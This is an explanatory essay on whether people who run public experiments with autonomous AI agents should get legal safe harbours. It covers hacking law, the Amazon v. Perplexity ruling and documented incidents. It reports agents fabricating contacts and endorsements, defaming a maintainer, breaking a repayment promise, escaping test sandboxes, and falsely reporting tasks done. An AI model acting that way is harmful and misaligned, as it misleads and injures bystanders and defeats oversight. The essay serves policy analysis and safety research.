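# Safe harbours for public experiments with risky autonomous agents

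## What a safe harbour does, and which experiments would need one

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that shields people from specified legal consequences for their conduct if they meet stated conditions. In computing, the best-known safe harbours protect people who probe other people's systems for security flaws and report what they find. More recently, researchers who test AI models have asked for similar protection. Autonomous agents are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions themselves, such as sending email, buying goods or running code. Artists, researchers and professional testers sometimes let these agents act among people who never agreed to deal with them, and the agents may break the law. A newer question is whether the people who run these experiments should be shielded from the legal consequences.

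Suppose an artist gives an agent an email account and $100 a week, and tells it to become well known in the city. The allowance matches that of the Random Darknet Shopper, a 2014 artwork whose bot bought goods at random from a darknet market. A gallery shows the agent's every message and purchase on a screen. In the first week, the agent writes to a few cafés to ask if they would hang a poster. By the fourth, it has emailed six hundred strangers, opened a marketplace account under an invented name, paid a courier to paste posters on a wall without the owner's knowledge, and guessed the password to a concert venue's booking calendar to add an event. The artist did not ask for any of this, and she learns about the calendar when the venue phones the gallery.

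The artist is the operator, the person who starts the agent and gives it its goal, tools and money. The developer is the company that built the agent's AI model. The venue, the owner of the wall and the six hundred strangers are bystanders, and any loss, damage or nuisance they suffer is spillover harm. A public experiment is a trial like this one, in which an agent acts on people or systems outside the experimenter's control, whether for art, research or testing.

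### Why the operator cannot list the acts in advance

An agent is an AI model joined to ordinary software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the software supplies tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and the model plans, uses a tool and plans again. Each step therefore depends on the result of the last one. If a café owner replies "try the venue next door", the agent emails that venue next, which the artist could not have known when she switched the agent on.

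How much this matters depends on how often a human steps in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and separates it from the range of things the agent can do. An agent with many tools has little autonomy if it keeps stopping for approval. The artist has chosen to give her agent wide powers and not require approvals, because she would find the exhibit dull if it asked her before every email.

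She could write prohibitions into the instructions, but a ban on sending more than twenty emails a day would not stop the agent from using couriers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes agents working in complex, changing situations towards goals that nobody has perfectly specified, and repeats a warning that a more sophisticated agent may get round a hard-coded restriction by causing the forbidden result another way. Employers and their staff have had a similar problem for centuries. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) divides it into problems of information, authority and loyalty: a person who delegates a task knows less than the delegate about what is going on, has to decide how much power to hand over, and cannot be sure that the delegate will serve that person's interests. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that when harmful behaviour would advance a competent agent's goal,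 the agent will sometimes engage in it "without asking or telling any human".

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was told to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting an email. It disabled its whole email client instead, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. It is hard to imagine an operator including that in a list of expected acts. But the same experiment suggests that, at least in early 2026, an agent could be unpredictable without showing much initiative. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the scheduling features that would have let them work unprompted, even when told to act autonomously. Shapira and colleagues allow that faulty scheduling software may explain part of this.

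### Three settings

A closed simulation gives the agent a false world, with invented correspondents, a pretend shop and fake money. The experimenter controls all of it and no stranger can be harmed, so hardly anyone has grounds for a legal complaint. The developer might, because its terms of service may forbid the test.

All of this assumes that containment works. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, recounts how an OpenAI agent under test found a previously unknown flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three companies during security tests. Masnick argues that "going rogue" is the wrong description because the agents were following their testers' instructions to reach a goal by any means necessary. Either way, experiments that nobody had meant to run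 in public affected outside companies.

In a live test, the agent works on real systems whose owners have agreed to it. *Agents of Chaos*, for example, put each agent on its own isolated virtual machine, connected it to a private server on the chat service Discord, and gave it an email account and unrestricted power to run commands. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. They often succeeded. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. In the artist's city, any of these could have ended in a lawsuit. Here the damage fell mainly on machines that the experimenters controlled and on people who had agreed to take part. Most hacking laws depend on authorisation, meaning permission from a system's owner to access it, which the owners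 here had given. But their permission doesn't cover people who never agreed to the test, and an agent with a working email account can in principle write to anyone.

The artist's project is a public experiment. A notice on the gallery wall informs visitors, but not other people the project affects, such as the owner of the postered wall. The artist could not have collected consent beforehand because she did not know whom the agent would approach. An operator can usually run a closed simulation or a live test without a safe harbour by taking care and getting signed consent from a few people. Only a public experiment fully raises the question of whether the law should excuse an operator for what happens to people who did not consent.

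### What an exemption can take away

The artist faces different kinds of trouble from several parties at once. Entering the venue's calendar with a guessed password may be a crime, and a prosecutor can bring charges for it. A regulator is more likely to act on the six hundred emails, and in many countries can fine the artist for sending unsolicited bulk mail or for displaying strangers' personal details in a gallery. The owner of the wall can sue for the cost of cleaning it. The marketplace can close the account for using a false name, and the developer can cut off the artist's access to the model if the project breaks its terms of use.

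An exemption may remove one of these and leave the rest in place. In a 2024 proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments to protect independent researchers who test their models: a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspension. A company that promised only not to sue could still suspend a researcher's account, and the fear of losing an account that other work depends on may be enough to stop the research.

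It also matters whose claim an exemption removes. The state gives up its own claim when it agrees not to prosecute, but a law that barred the wall's owner from suing for cleaning costs would leave the owner to pay them. Bystanders can therefore accept protection from prosecution far more easily than protection from suits for damages, and a proposal for "immunity" that doesn't specify which kind leaves the hardest question unresolved.

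### Four legal forms

The weakest form of safe harbour is a prosecutor's policy. The main US federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which both prosecutors and private parties can enforce. Under *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of the US Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors, a prosecutor should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended to carry out, good-faith security research. That means testing solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. This does not help the artist, because her agent was trying to publicise an event. Another passage is more useful to her. In it, the Department declines to treat a fictional account on a hiring, housing or rental website as a federal hacking crime merely because the site's terms prohibit it. By the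 same reasoning, the false name on the marketplace should not lead to a CFAA charge, though the guessed password still might.

Even a researcher who fits the definition gets only limited protection. The Department adopted this policy in May 2022 to replace one from 2014, and could replace it again. By its own terms, the policy gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court. As Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, it also has no effect on civil claims, so a company that objects to the research can still sue.

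A statutory defence gives stronger protection because it is part of an Act and a defendant can rely on it in court. As Woolslayer explains in *A Safer Future for Security Research* (2025), a researcher who gained unauthorised access, and so meets the basic elements of the offence, can still escape conviction by showing a recognised justification. Portugal adopted a provision of this type in Decree-Law 125/2025, which took effect on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). Other countries have moved more slowly. Germany's justice ministry introduced a draft law in November 2024, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports, and in late 2025 a British minister announced plans for a defence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act. Such a defence works only in the country that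 enacts it and only for the offences it names. The artist's agent can write to people in three countries in a morning, so one country's defence may not cover everything it does.

Private organisations can promise not to sue. HackerOne, a company that hosts programmes for reporting security flaws, supplies standard wording for an organisation to declare that it regards good-faith research on its systems as authorised and will take no legal action over it. It has a separate version for research on AI systems. The declaration also makes a charge of unauthorised access much weaker, because the owner has authorised the access. But it binds only the organisation that makes it, and Woolslayer, policy counsel at HackerOne, concedes that researchers remain exposed to anyone outside the programme. This may be tolerable for a security tester with one target, but the artist would need a promise from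 everybody her agent might contact. If she could list them all, she could ask for their consent instead.

The last form is a licence granted in advance, with which a public authority allows a particular applicant to run a particular trial. One example is a regulatory sandbox, in which the regulator relaxes or waives certain rules for a supervised trial of limited length. (This is different from the sandbox that confines software.) Applicants normally describe what they intend to do, but the artist again cannot, because she does not know. A workable licence for an agent would probably have to limit quantities and places instead, for example by capping daily emails and total spending and excluding systems that require a password. The legislature would also have to decide whether the licence bars an injured bystander's claim, reduces the sum recoverable or leaves the claim unaffected.

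### Five questions for any protection

These forms differ so much that an operator can learn very little from the label "safe harbour". Five questions distinguish them, and Portugal's provision, as Woolslayer summarises it, illustrates how to apply these questions.

1. Who qualifies? In Portugal, someone who acts only to find vulnerabilities and seeks no improper financial gain.
2. Which acts does it cover? Proportionate testing, even without the owner's explicit permission. Phishing, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), credential theft, malware and attacks that overload a system all fall outside it.
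3. What care does it demand? The researcher must not disrupt systems, damage or alter data, or copy more than necessary.
4. What must the operator do afterwards? Report the flaw immediately to the system's owner, the holder of the data and the national cybersecurity authority, and delete any data obtained within ten days of the repair.
5. Whose claims does it bar? The research is "not punishable", which is the language of criminal law. Compensation for someone who lost money is a separate matter.

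The artist fails the first question because she was not looking for vulnerabilities. A researcher who sent out an agent to look for them would pass the first but might fail the second, if the agent chose to get into a system by sending a misleading email to someone who worked there.

### The case for exemption and the case against

Supporters of an exemption can argue that laboratory tests miss problems that appear in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that existing tests do not reliably reflect how AI systems perform in real-world settings. Shapira and colleagues similarly find that agent safety tests are too constrained and rarely tried in messy social settings, while agents are already in wide use. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. The public will encounter agents whether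 or not anyone studies what happens, and a single well-documented failure can be enough to prove that a weakness exists. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposal also warns that legal risk keeps conscientious researchers away from flaws that malicious users go on exploiting. If only testers selected by companies may investigate, the public has to rely on those companies for the results.

Opponents can first point out that the owner of the wall did not volunteer and will get no particular benefit from the exhibition. Ordinary liability gives the artist a reason to cap the spending, read the outgoing mail and switch the agent off in the second week, and an exemption weakens that reason when she is least able to predict what the agent will do. It would also attract impostors, such as spammers who rent a gallery to pass as artists. When the Department of Justice announced its policy for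 security researchers, it warned that claiming to do research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith, and art is a much broader category than security research. Existing safe harbours require conduct designed to avoid harm, which is difficult to promise for software whose acts the operator cannot foresee. The experiments also may not need to involve strangers, since Shapira and colleagues documented failures in eleven case studies with twenty researchers who had agreed to take part.

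## What agents released in public have taught, and what they cost bystanders

Whether an exemption is worth having depends partly on how much operators learn from running agents in public and what bystanders lose as a result. Since April 2025, a few operators have done this for long enough to leave a record. The longest record comes from the AI Village, a group of agents that work in front of an online audience. AI Digest, a publisher belonging to the non-profit Sage, runs it.

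### What the AI Village found

Each agent in the Village has its own computer, full internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat. Staff post a goal, such as raising money for charity, and then mostly watch. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that nineteen models pursued sixteen goals between April and December 2025, and that each goal took 20 to 80 hours of running time. The project began with four agents working two hours every weekday. By June 2026 it had more than fifteen working four hours a day, at a cost of about $10,000 a month, according to *How the AI Village works* by co-creator Adam Binksmith. In a normal week, staff send one message to set the goal and perhaps one to four more. When agents wander off the goal, staff often let them continue to see how far they go.

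The agents have done some things that many people would not have expected in early 2025. They raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to a live event in a park, with viewers advising them in the chat. Later, with viewers shut out, they recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed themselves, though it lacked a control condition, and gained 98 subscribers to a blog in a week.

The agents also failed in ways that a benchmark would probably have missed. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents accepted that it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported for two weeks that it was trapped and published a plea for help, but it was actually clicking in the wrong place. Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' written reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would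 make something up and then did so. Tekofsky also reports that the agents improved rapidly, and that the models of late 2025 stayed on task much longer than those of the spring.

Tekofsky calls these findings existence proofs and warns against generalising from them. The Village runs one copy of each model with one accumulated memory, so nobody can tell whether Gemini's plea for help came from the model or from a string of early errors in its notes. Even so, Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* cites recent work that calls for long trials of this kind, because groups of agents face pressures that single agents do not. *My pitch for the AI Village*, a donor's appeal, argues that the project educates the public, because people who watch the agents see both how capable they are and how readily they break their makers' rules. It also concedes that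 the project may add to the hype and so help AI companies.

But most of the Village's findings did not depend on contact with outsiders. The belief in a nonexistent contact list spread through a private group chat, and Gemini's misclicks happened on its own computer. The fundraising and the park event did require outsiders, but the donors and guests chose to take part.

### The emails

In the autumn of 2025, AI Village's staff asked its agents to reduce global poverty and then to create a popular daily puzzle game. One agent built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting the tool and the game to charities and games journalists. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of these emails contained false statements. The only charity to answer, Heifer International, turned the agents down twice. One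 agent told the others that Heifer's reply amounted to "social proof", and the agents increasingly misrepresented the refusal in later emails, eventually claiming that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide. They also made up testimonials from teachers to promote the game.

The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen of the emails reached anyone. This made most of the experiment a closed test by accident, but the staff learned no less from it. They found the falsehoods by reading the outgoing mail, and a bounced email is as good evidence of fabrication as a delivered one. Heifer's two refusals were the only outside contribution, and a staff member posing as a charity could have written them.

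The documented harms to outsiders were the time they spent on a few dozen misleading emails and the misuse of Heifer's name. There is no sign of anything worse, such as a charity steering poor families to an untested tool because of a false endorsement.

AI Digest published its account of the emails on 21 November. On 22 December the staff gave ten agents the new goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. The agents chose to send thank-you emails and counted the ones they sent. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a Claude-written summary that may contain errors, reports that they had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day and received one confirmed warm reply, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business. Some developers hide their email addresses on GitHub, the site where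 programmers share code. One agent got round this by adding ".patch" to the web address of a developer's code change, which shows the author's email address.

It used this trick to find Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike received six paragraphs of gratitude on Christmas Day and responded furiously in public. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, another developer, wrote back asking someone to explain to the whole Village that spamming people is not kindness.

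This harm is easy to exaggerate. If all 157 acts were emails and each took two minutes to read, strangers lost about five hours in total. Binksmith, responding to Willison's *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025), thought the wasted time was minimal but admitted that people had reacted more negatively than the team predicted. Willison objected instead that a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's attention, and that the Village had handed this decision to software without anyone reviewing the messages.

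The project also put recipients' privacy at risk. Pike's email ended with a notice that the project publishes all conversations with the agent by default, so a recipient who replied without reading to the end would not have known this. The notice did identify the sender as an AI, a disclosure that University of Zurich researchers did not make when they posted AI-written comments on Reddit.

Neither AI Digest nor Willison mentions any compensation, and it would be hard to set a suitable sum for two minutes of annoyance. The staff did change the rules. They told the agents to stop emailing people who had not written first, and then to stop posting code contributions or comments on GitHub. Binksmith conceded that they should have acted sooner, when the agents began writing to charities. Under the system in place by June 2026, an agent that wants to contact a real person must submit the recipient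 and the text to the staff, who approve the message only if it offers that person "substantial value".

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The Village's agents mildly annoyed many people, but in February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun did more serious harm to one. It had proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. According to the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry, Shambaugh reported that the agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". The post made claims that he disputes.

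Nobody knew who ran the agent. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used the agent's public GitHub activity to show that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own. This pattern is decent evidence that software was doing the work, but a person could still have told the software what to write, and Shambaugh left that possibility open at the time.

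The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to tools, memory and a schedule. It had its own accounts and instructions to look for projects, write code and submit it. The operator claimed that they gave it very little guidance and that they neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. The operator says that when the agent reported negative feedback, they replied, "You should act more professional."

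Shambaugh was surprised by how ordinary the agent's instructions were. Its personality file contained no tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The instructions were to have strong opinions, push back and not "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and they allowed anything except being obnoxious and leaking private information. Shambaugh came to believe the operator's claim that the agent had probably written the post unprompted.

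If so, the episode usefully shows that a few lines of swaggering prose can be enough to make an agent attack a named person. But it was badly run as an experiment. The operator switched among models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did, and it is therefore hard to tell which model behaved this way. The personality file included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, so the published version may differ from what the operator first wrote. The operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), and presumably much of the evidence with it. By contrast, the Village's public logs let Willison, an outsider, reconstruct the email to Pike almost minute by minute.

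Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a reply. About a quarter of the people who commented on the affair took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had fabricated and attributed to him, for which the reporter apologised. He also feared lasting damage to his name, but says his reply has averted it "for now". He was unusually well placed to respond, because he recognised at once that the author was an agent and had already removed much of his personal information from the internet. He predicts, plausibly, that the next thousand targets will be less ready.

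As for compensation, he received an apology that began with "if". The operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

None of this was needed to answer the stated question of whether an agent can contribute to open-source software. The operator could have asked a project to take part, and had little reason to presume consent, since many maintainers are wary of such agents. Even the Scientific Python community's template policy for software projects, which welcomes AI-assisted contributions, asks people not to let fully autonomous agents submit code.

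### What willing subjects have shown

In the same weeks as the attack on Shambaugh, Shapira and colleagues ran a live test with willing researchers, who found at least ten significant security breaches among six agents. One researcher told an agent they did not own that their request was urgent, and obtained a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine unrelated to them. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when a researcher asked for the email containing it, the agent provided the entire email, including the number and bank details.

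The second leak exposed nobody, because the team had invented the man whose details the agent gave away. The owner of the agent that wrecked its own email client had to reinstall the program, and complained, "You broke my toy". In one of the eleven case studies, agents passed libellous claims to one another. This resembles what happened to Shambaugh, except that the people involved had agreed to the risk. The study did have a small effect beyond its participants. One agent wrote about the email affair on Moltbook, the social network for agents, and another agent there put it on a list of "arrests" for credential theft. The researchers learned of this from acquaintances outside the laboratory.

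Fully simulated trials have produced dishonesty as well. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, built Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a shop with imaginary customers. According to AIport, one customer asked for a refund on an expired chocolate bar. Claude promised one, deliberated at length about the money, never paid, and later listed refund avoidance among its successful strategies. It also lied to suppliers and fixed prices with other AIs.

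A real shop would be a sensible next step from such a simulation. Customers choose whether to buy, they know the price, and the operator can refund them if the agent cheats them. The Village's agents did something similar in 2025, when they competed to sell their own merchandise. They took about $200, largely from people who already followed the project. Even questions about social life may not need unwilling subjects. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a community gathering in June 2026 where the organisers gave participants personal agents to see whether these would help people form relationships or get in the way.

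Experiments on people who have not agreed to them mainly add knowledge of how those people react. Binksmith's team could not have learned from a simulation how angry a Christmas email could make people, and Shambaugh could not have learned from one that a quarter of commenters would side with a machine. These are real findings, but an operator can observe such reactions only by causing the annoyance or injury. Sometimes there is a less harmful way to learn the same thing. For example, the Village's staff could have asked twenty programmers whether they would like a thank-you note from an AI.

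Agents may behave differently when they think a test isn't real, which is a better argument for running them in public, but a public setting doesn't solve the problem. Tekofsky reports that the Village's agents increasingly assumed they were in training or under evaluation, and Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as 31 December 2025 "in this simulation" while connected to the live internet. An agent that believes this may treat real people as if they were simulated. Closed tests have their own risk, since they don't always stay closed, as the laboratory break-ins of 2026 showed.

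### Agents with money

The loan that a Village agent took in August 2026 shows what a public trial can add to a simulation. The staff told Claude Opus 4.6 to build up as much mana, a play currency, as it could on the prediction market Manifold. It began with 500 mana and accepted a loan of 5,000 from a stranger. On 5 August it wrote that it absolutely intended to repay, but two days later it refused because repayment would contradict its goal. It also bet that it would not repay. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, another AI-written summary, it finished with about 44 mana in cash and some 45 unresolved bets.

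Vending-Bench had already shown a model protecting its profits by breaking a promise, but the simulation had no crowd. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a viewer writing as floomf2653, reconstructs the episode from the Village's recordings. Opus 4.6 had bet heavily on a tennis player after hallucinating two of his titles. When it discovered the error, it considered selling at a loss to repay its loan. Then an intruder got into its account and took 1,765 mana, which it later got back. A second agent, whose job that week was to look after the other agents' well-being, began to describe requests for repayment as a "pressure campaign". Within the hour, Opus 4.6 had written an instruction into its memory to ignore all pressure over the loan.

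After that, nothing the users tried had any effect. One sent the agent 5,000 mana and asked it to put this toward the debt, but it still would not pay. The lender had received 100. This explanation is one viewer's reading of one run, and the agent might have defaulted anyway. But it describes in checkable detail how a second agent with good instructions can make the first one worse, which a designer of shop simulations would probably not have thought of. The bystanders lost only play money, and they had chosen to deal with an AI.

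In February 2026 Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, launched an experimental trading agent to turn $50,000 into $1 million. A stranger asked it for four units of a cryptocurrency to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that, after a session reset, the agent sent him about $441,000 worth of its own coin. The loss fell first on the agent's own wallet. Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, says that the publicity drove up trading, that the coin's value recovered within an hour and that fees flowed back to the agent. Anyone who sold during that hour may have done less well.

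An operator can prevent a loss like that with a spending limit, but the limit does little to protect anyone else. In September 2026 Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, published an email from an agent that had a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10 (Schneier 2026, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). According to the email, the agent had three rules: not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and not to claim to be human. These are good rules, but none of them stopped it from writing to a stranger. The operator could lose at most the $4.75 in the wallet, but nothing limited how much of other people's time the agent could take up.

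### What made the harm larger or smaller

These are a handful of uncontrolled cases, and operators who caused no trouble may have gone unnoticed, so any comparison is rough. The Village offers a better one than most. In the week before the acts of kindness, the staff had its agents play each other in an online chess tournament. The agents behaved no better that week, and the only checkmates came from agents that used a chess program instead of choosing their own moves, but the cheating affected only the players. A week later, much the same agents had the goal of doing as many acts of kindness as possible for the public, so their behaviour affected people outside the Village.

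An open-ended goal is therefore most dangerous when an agent pursues it by acting on other people. The phrase "as many as you can" increases the danger, because an agent can count what it sends much more easily than it can find out whether anyone was pleased. MJ Rathbun's goal of contributing to other people's projects had the same defect, because any maintainer who refused a contribution was an obstacle to it.

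The agents' ability to contact strangers did more than anything else to turn misbehaviour into harm. Without it, the Heifer claims would have stayed in a log and the attack on Shambaugh in a file on a disk. The volume of messages adds to the problem. The writer of AI Weirdness received six emails from an agent within a minute. A limit on messages would protect bystanders, much as a spending limit protects operators. One email per agent per day would have held the Christmas campaign to at most fifty emails.

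Any such limit needs to cover every channel. Binksmith's approval rule exempts contact with AIs outside the Village, but agents can be a nuisance there too. During the Village's 2026 fundraiser, a Claude Opus agent joined ClawPrint, a blogging site for agents. The site had 37 writers, and a person presumably pays for its server. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that this one agent had posted 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments.

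Human checking has worked better than its critics might expect. When the agents recruited people for their experiment, the staff stepped in to stop them from misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. Checking reduces some of the autonomy under study, but the Village kept running under its approval rule, with more agents than before, and its agents still organised a park clean-up. The weakness is enforcement. The staff tell the agents to ask first, but an agent with a browser could ignore them and, as Willison points out, open a free email account elsewhere.

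Checking also fails when nobody acts on the results. Rathbun's operator learned from the agent that people were objecting, and replied with one sentence of advice. The Village's staff had a month's warning before Christmas.

Finally, it matters whether a bystander can find a person to complain to. Complaining to the agent is a poor substitute, since Binksmith says that the Village's agents often do not read incoming mail. The email Pike received gave "Claude Opus 4.5" as its author, and some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. But the email also included the project's web address, which led Willison to the organisation behind it. The project's co-creator answered him in public and changed the rules. Shambaugh had nobody to write to, so he had to ask on his blog for the agent's owner to come forward. Meanwhile, the agent kept submitting code to other people's projects.

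## Who answers in law for what an experimental agent does

Without a safe harbour, an operator whose agent breaks the law faces the ordinary rules, most of which legislators wrote for people who act in person. In one famous case, American judges had to decide whether a hacking law covered an experiment that got out of its author's control. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, and he designed the program, now known as the Morris worm, to spread without attracting attention. It got into some machines by guessing passwords. Morris badly underestimated how often it would copy itself onto computers that already had it, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities slowed down or crashed.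 Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was too clogged for them to arrive in time.

A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA. In his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he argued that the government should have had to prove that he meant to cause the damage. The court held that, under the statute as it then stood, the government had to prove only that he intended to get into the computers. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress has since rewritten the provisions on damage, but anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation is still liable for damage they cause recklessly, and can be liable even for damage they could not have expected.

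Experimenters who plan an intrusion therefore cannot escape liability by showing that they misjudged its size. A researcher who tells an agent to try common passwords on strangers' websites is in Morris's position, even if the agent was supposed to try ten sites and tried ten thousand. The artist whose agent got into a concert venue's calendar is in a better position than Morris, who wrote code to enter other people's machines, because she wrote no such code and did not expect any intrusion.

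### The elements of a hacking charge

The CFAA contains several offences, and the one that best fits the venue's calendar is obtaining information from a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, listed what a private claimant must prove:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
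2. They had no authorisation, or went beyond what they had.
3. They obtained information by doing so.
4. The computer was a "protected" one.
5. Someone lost at least $5,000 within a year as a result.

A prosecutor bringing the basic criminal charge has to prove everything on this list except the $5,000.

Much of it would be hard for the artist's lawyer to dispute. Nearly every computer on the internet is protected, because the definition includes any machine used in interstate commerce or communication. The agent obtained information when it read the calendar. It had no authorisation, since it guessed the password the venue used to keep outsiders out. The remaining questions are who accessed the calendar and whether that person intended to.

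The agent cannot be the guilty party. The offence applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Smith took this to mean a person or an organisation. He wrote that the software is a tool, however advanced it is. If anyone committed the offence, it must have been a person who used the agent to access the computer.

The artist's best defence is that she lacked intent. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the Justice Department's guidance to federal prosecutors, who must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised "at the time of the defendant's conduct". The artist did not know that the venue had an online calendar until the venue rang the gallery after the access, and what she learned then cannot make her earlier conduct intentional.

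Her position gets worse after the phone call. Suppose she leaves the agent running with the same goal and the same tools, and it opens the calendar again on Friday. By now she knows that the calendar is private and that her agent can open it. She can still argue that she only failed to prevent the second access and did not intend it. But a jury might infer that she was content for it to happen, particularly if the exhibition was drawing crowds.

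An artist cannot protect herself by deliberately avoiding knowledge of what her agent does. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that people count as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An artist who saw her agent trying passwords and then switched off the log would be at risk, but one who never got round to reading the log probably would not be, because carelessness does not count as knowledge.

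An operator who never checks on its agents faces less risk of liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act than one who checks and reacts slowly, which discourages monitoring. The AI Village's staff, for example, knew what their agents were doing once they had read the false claims about Heifer International. Other areas of law correct this incentive, but only for some kinds of harm.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

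The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 4 August 2026 concerned a much tamer agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. While working, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. Perplexity launched the assistant anyway, and chose not to have it send the identifying signal that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued.

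The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. The user's browser had communicated with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never had. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon "with the help of the Assistant to carry out specific acts", and that receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not by themselves mean Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Finally, they noted that if Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers illegally, as Amazon argued, ordinary shoppers who switched on the assistant might be its accomplices.

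The judges were reviewing a temporary order, so they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the website's owner has refused. An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), suggests that it may not be. In that case, the court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the part of civil law that covers wrongs such as negligence and defamation, and whether some other developer might control an agent closely enough to count as the one accessing the website.

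The judges protected the toolmaker by attributing the assistant's actions to the user, which is uncomfortable for people who run experiments. Attributing them to the user makes sense in a shopping case, where the user asks for a kettle from Amazon and the assistant goes there to look for one. Perplexity itself argued that the assistant had no intent beyond the user's instructions. The reasoning fits the artist's case less well, because she told her agent only to become well known in the city, and it chose the venue, the calendar and the password itself.

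A court might still say that she accessed the calendar, because she started the agent. The technical side of the ruling supports this, since a server she rents to run the agent would contact the venue's computer directly, much as the Comet user's browser contacted Amazon's. Alternatively, a court might attribute the access to the developer, reasoning that when the user directs so little, the company whose model plans each step directs the rest. Or it might find that nobody intentionally accessed the calendar. This last outcome seems the most likely under the present wording, because the rule of lenity favours it, and it would leave the venue with no CFAA claim against anyone.

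California's hacking law also covers a person who knowingly and without permission "causes" a computer to be accessed, which describes the artist much better. But she would still have to have acted knowingly, and the Ninth Circuit judges dealt with the state and federal claims together, using the same reasoning.

Perplexity's defence does not help a company that tests its own model. Such a company is both developer and operator. It chooses the task and runs the agent on its own machines, and there is no customer whom a court could hold responsible.

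### The laboratory break-ins of 2026

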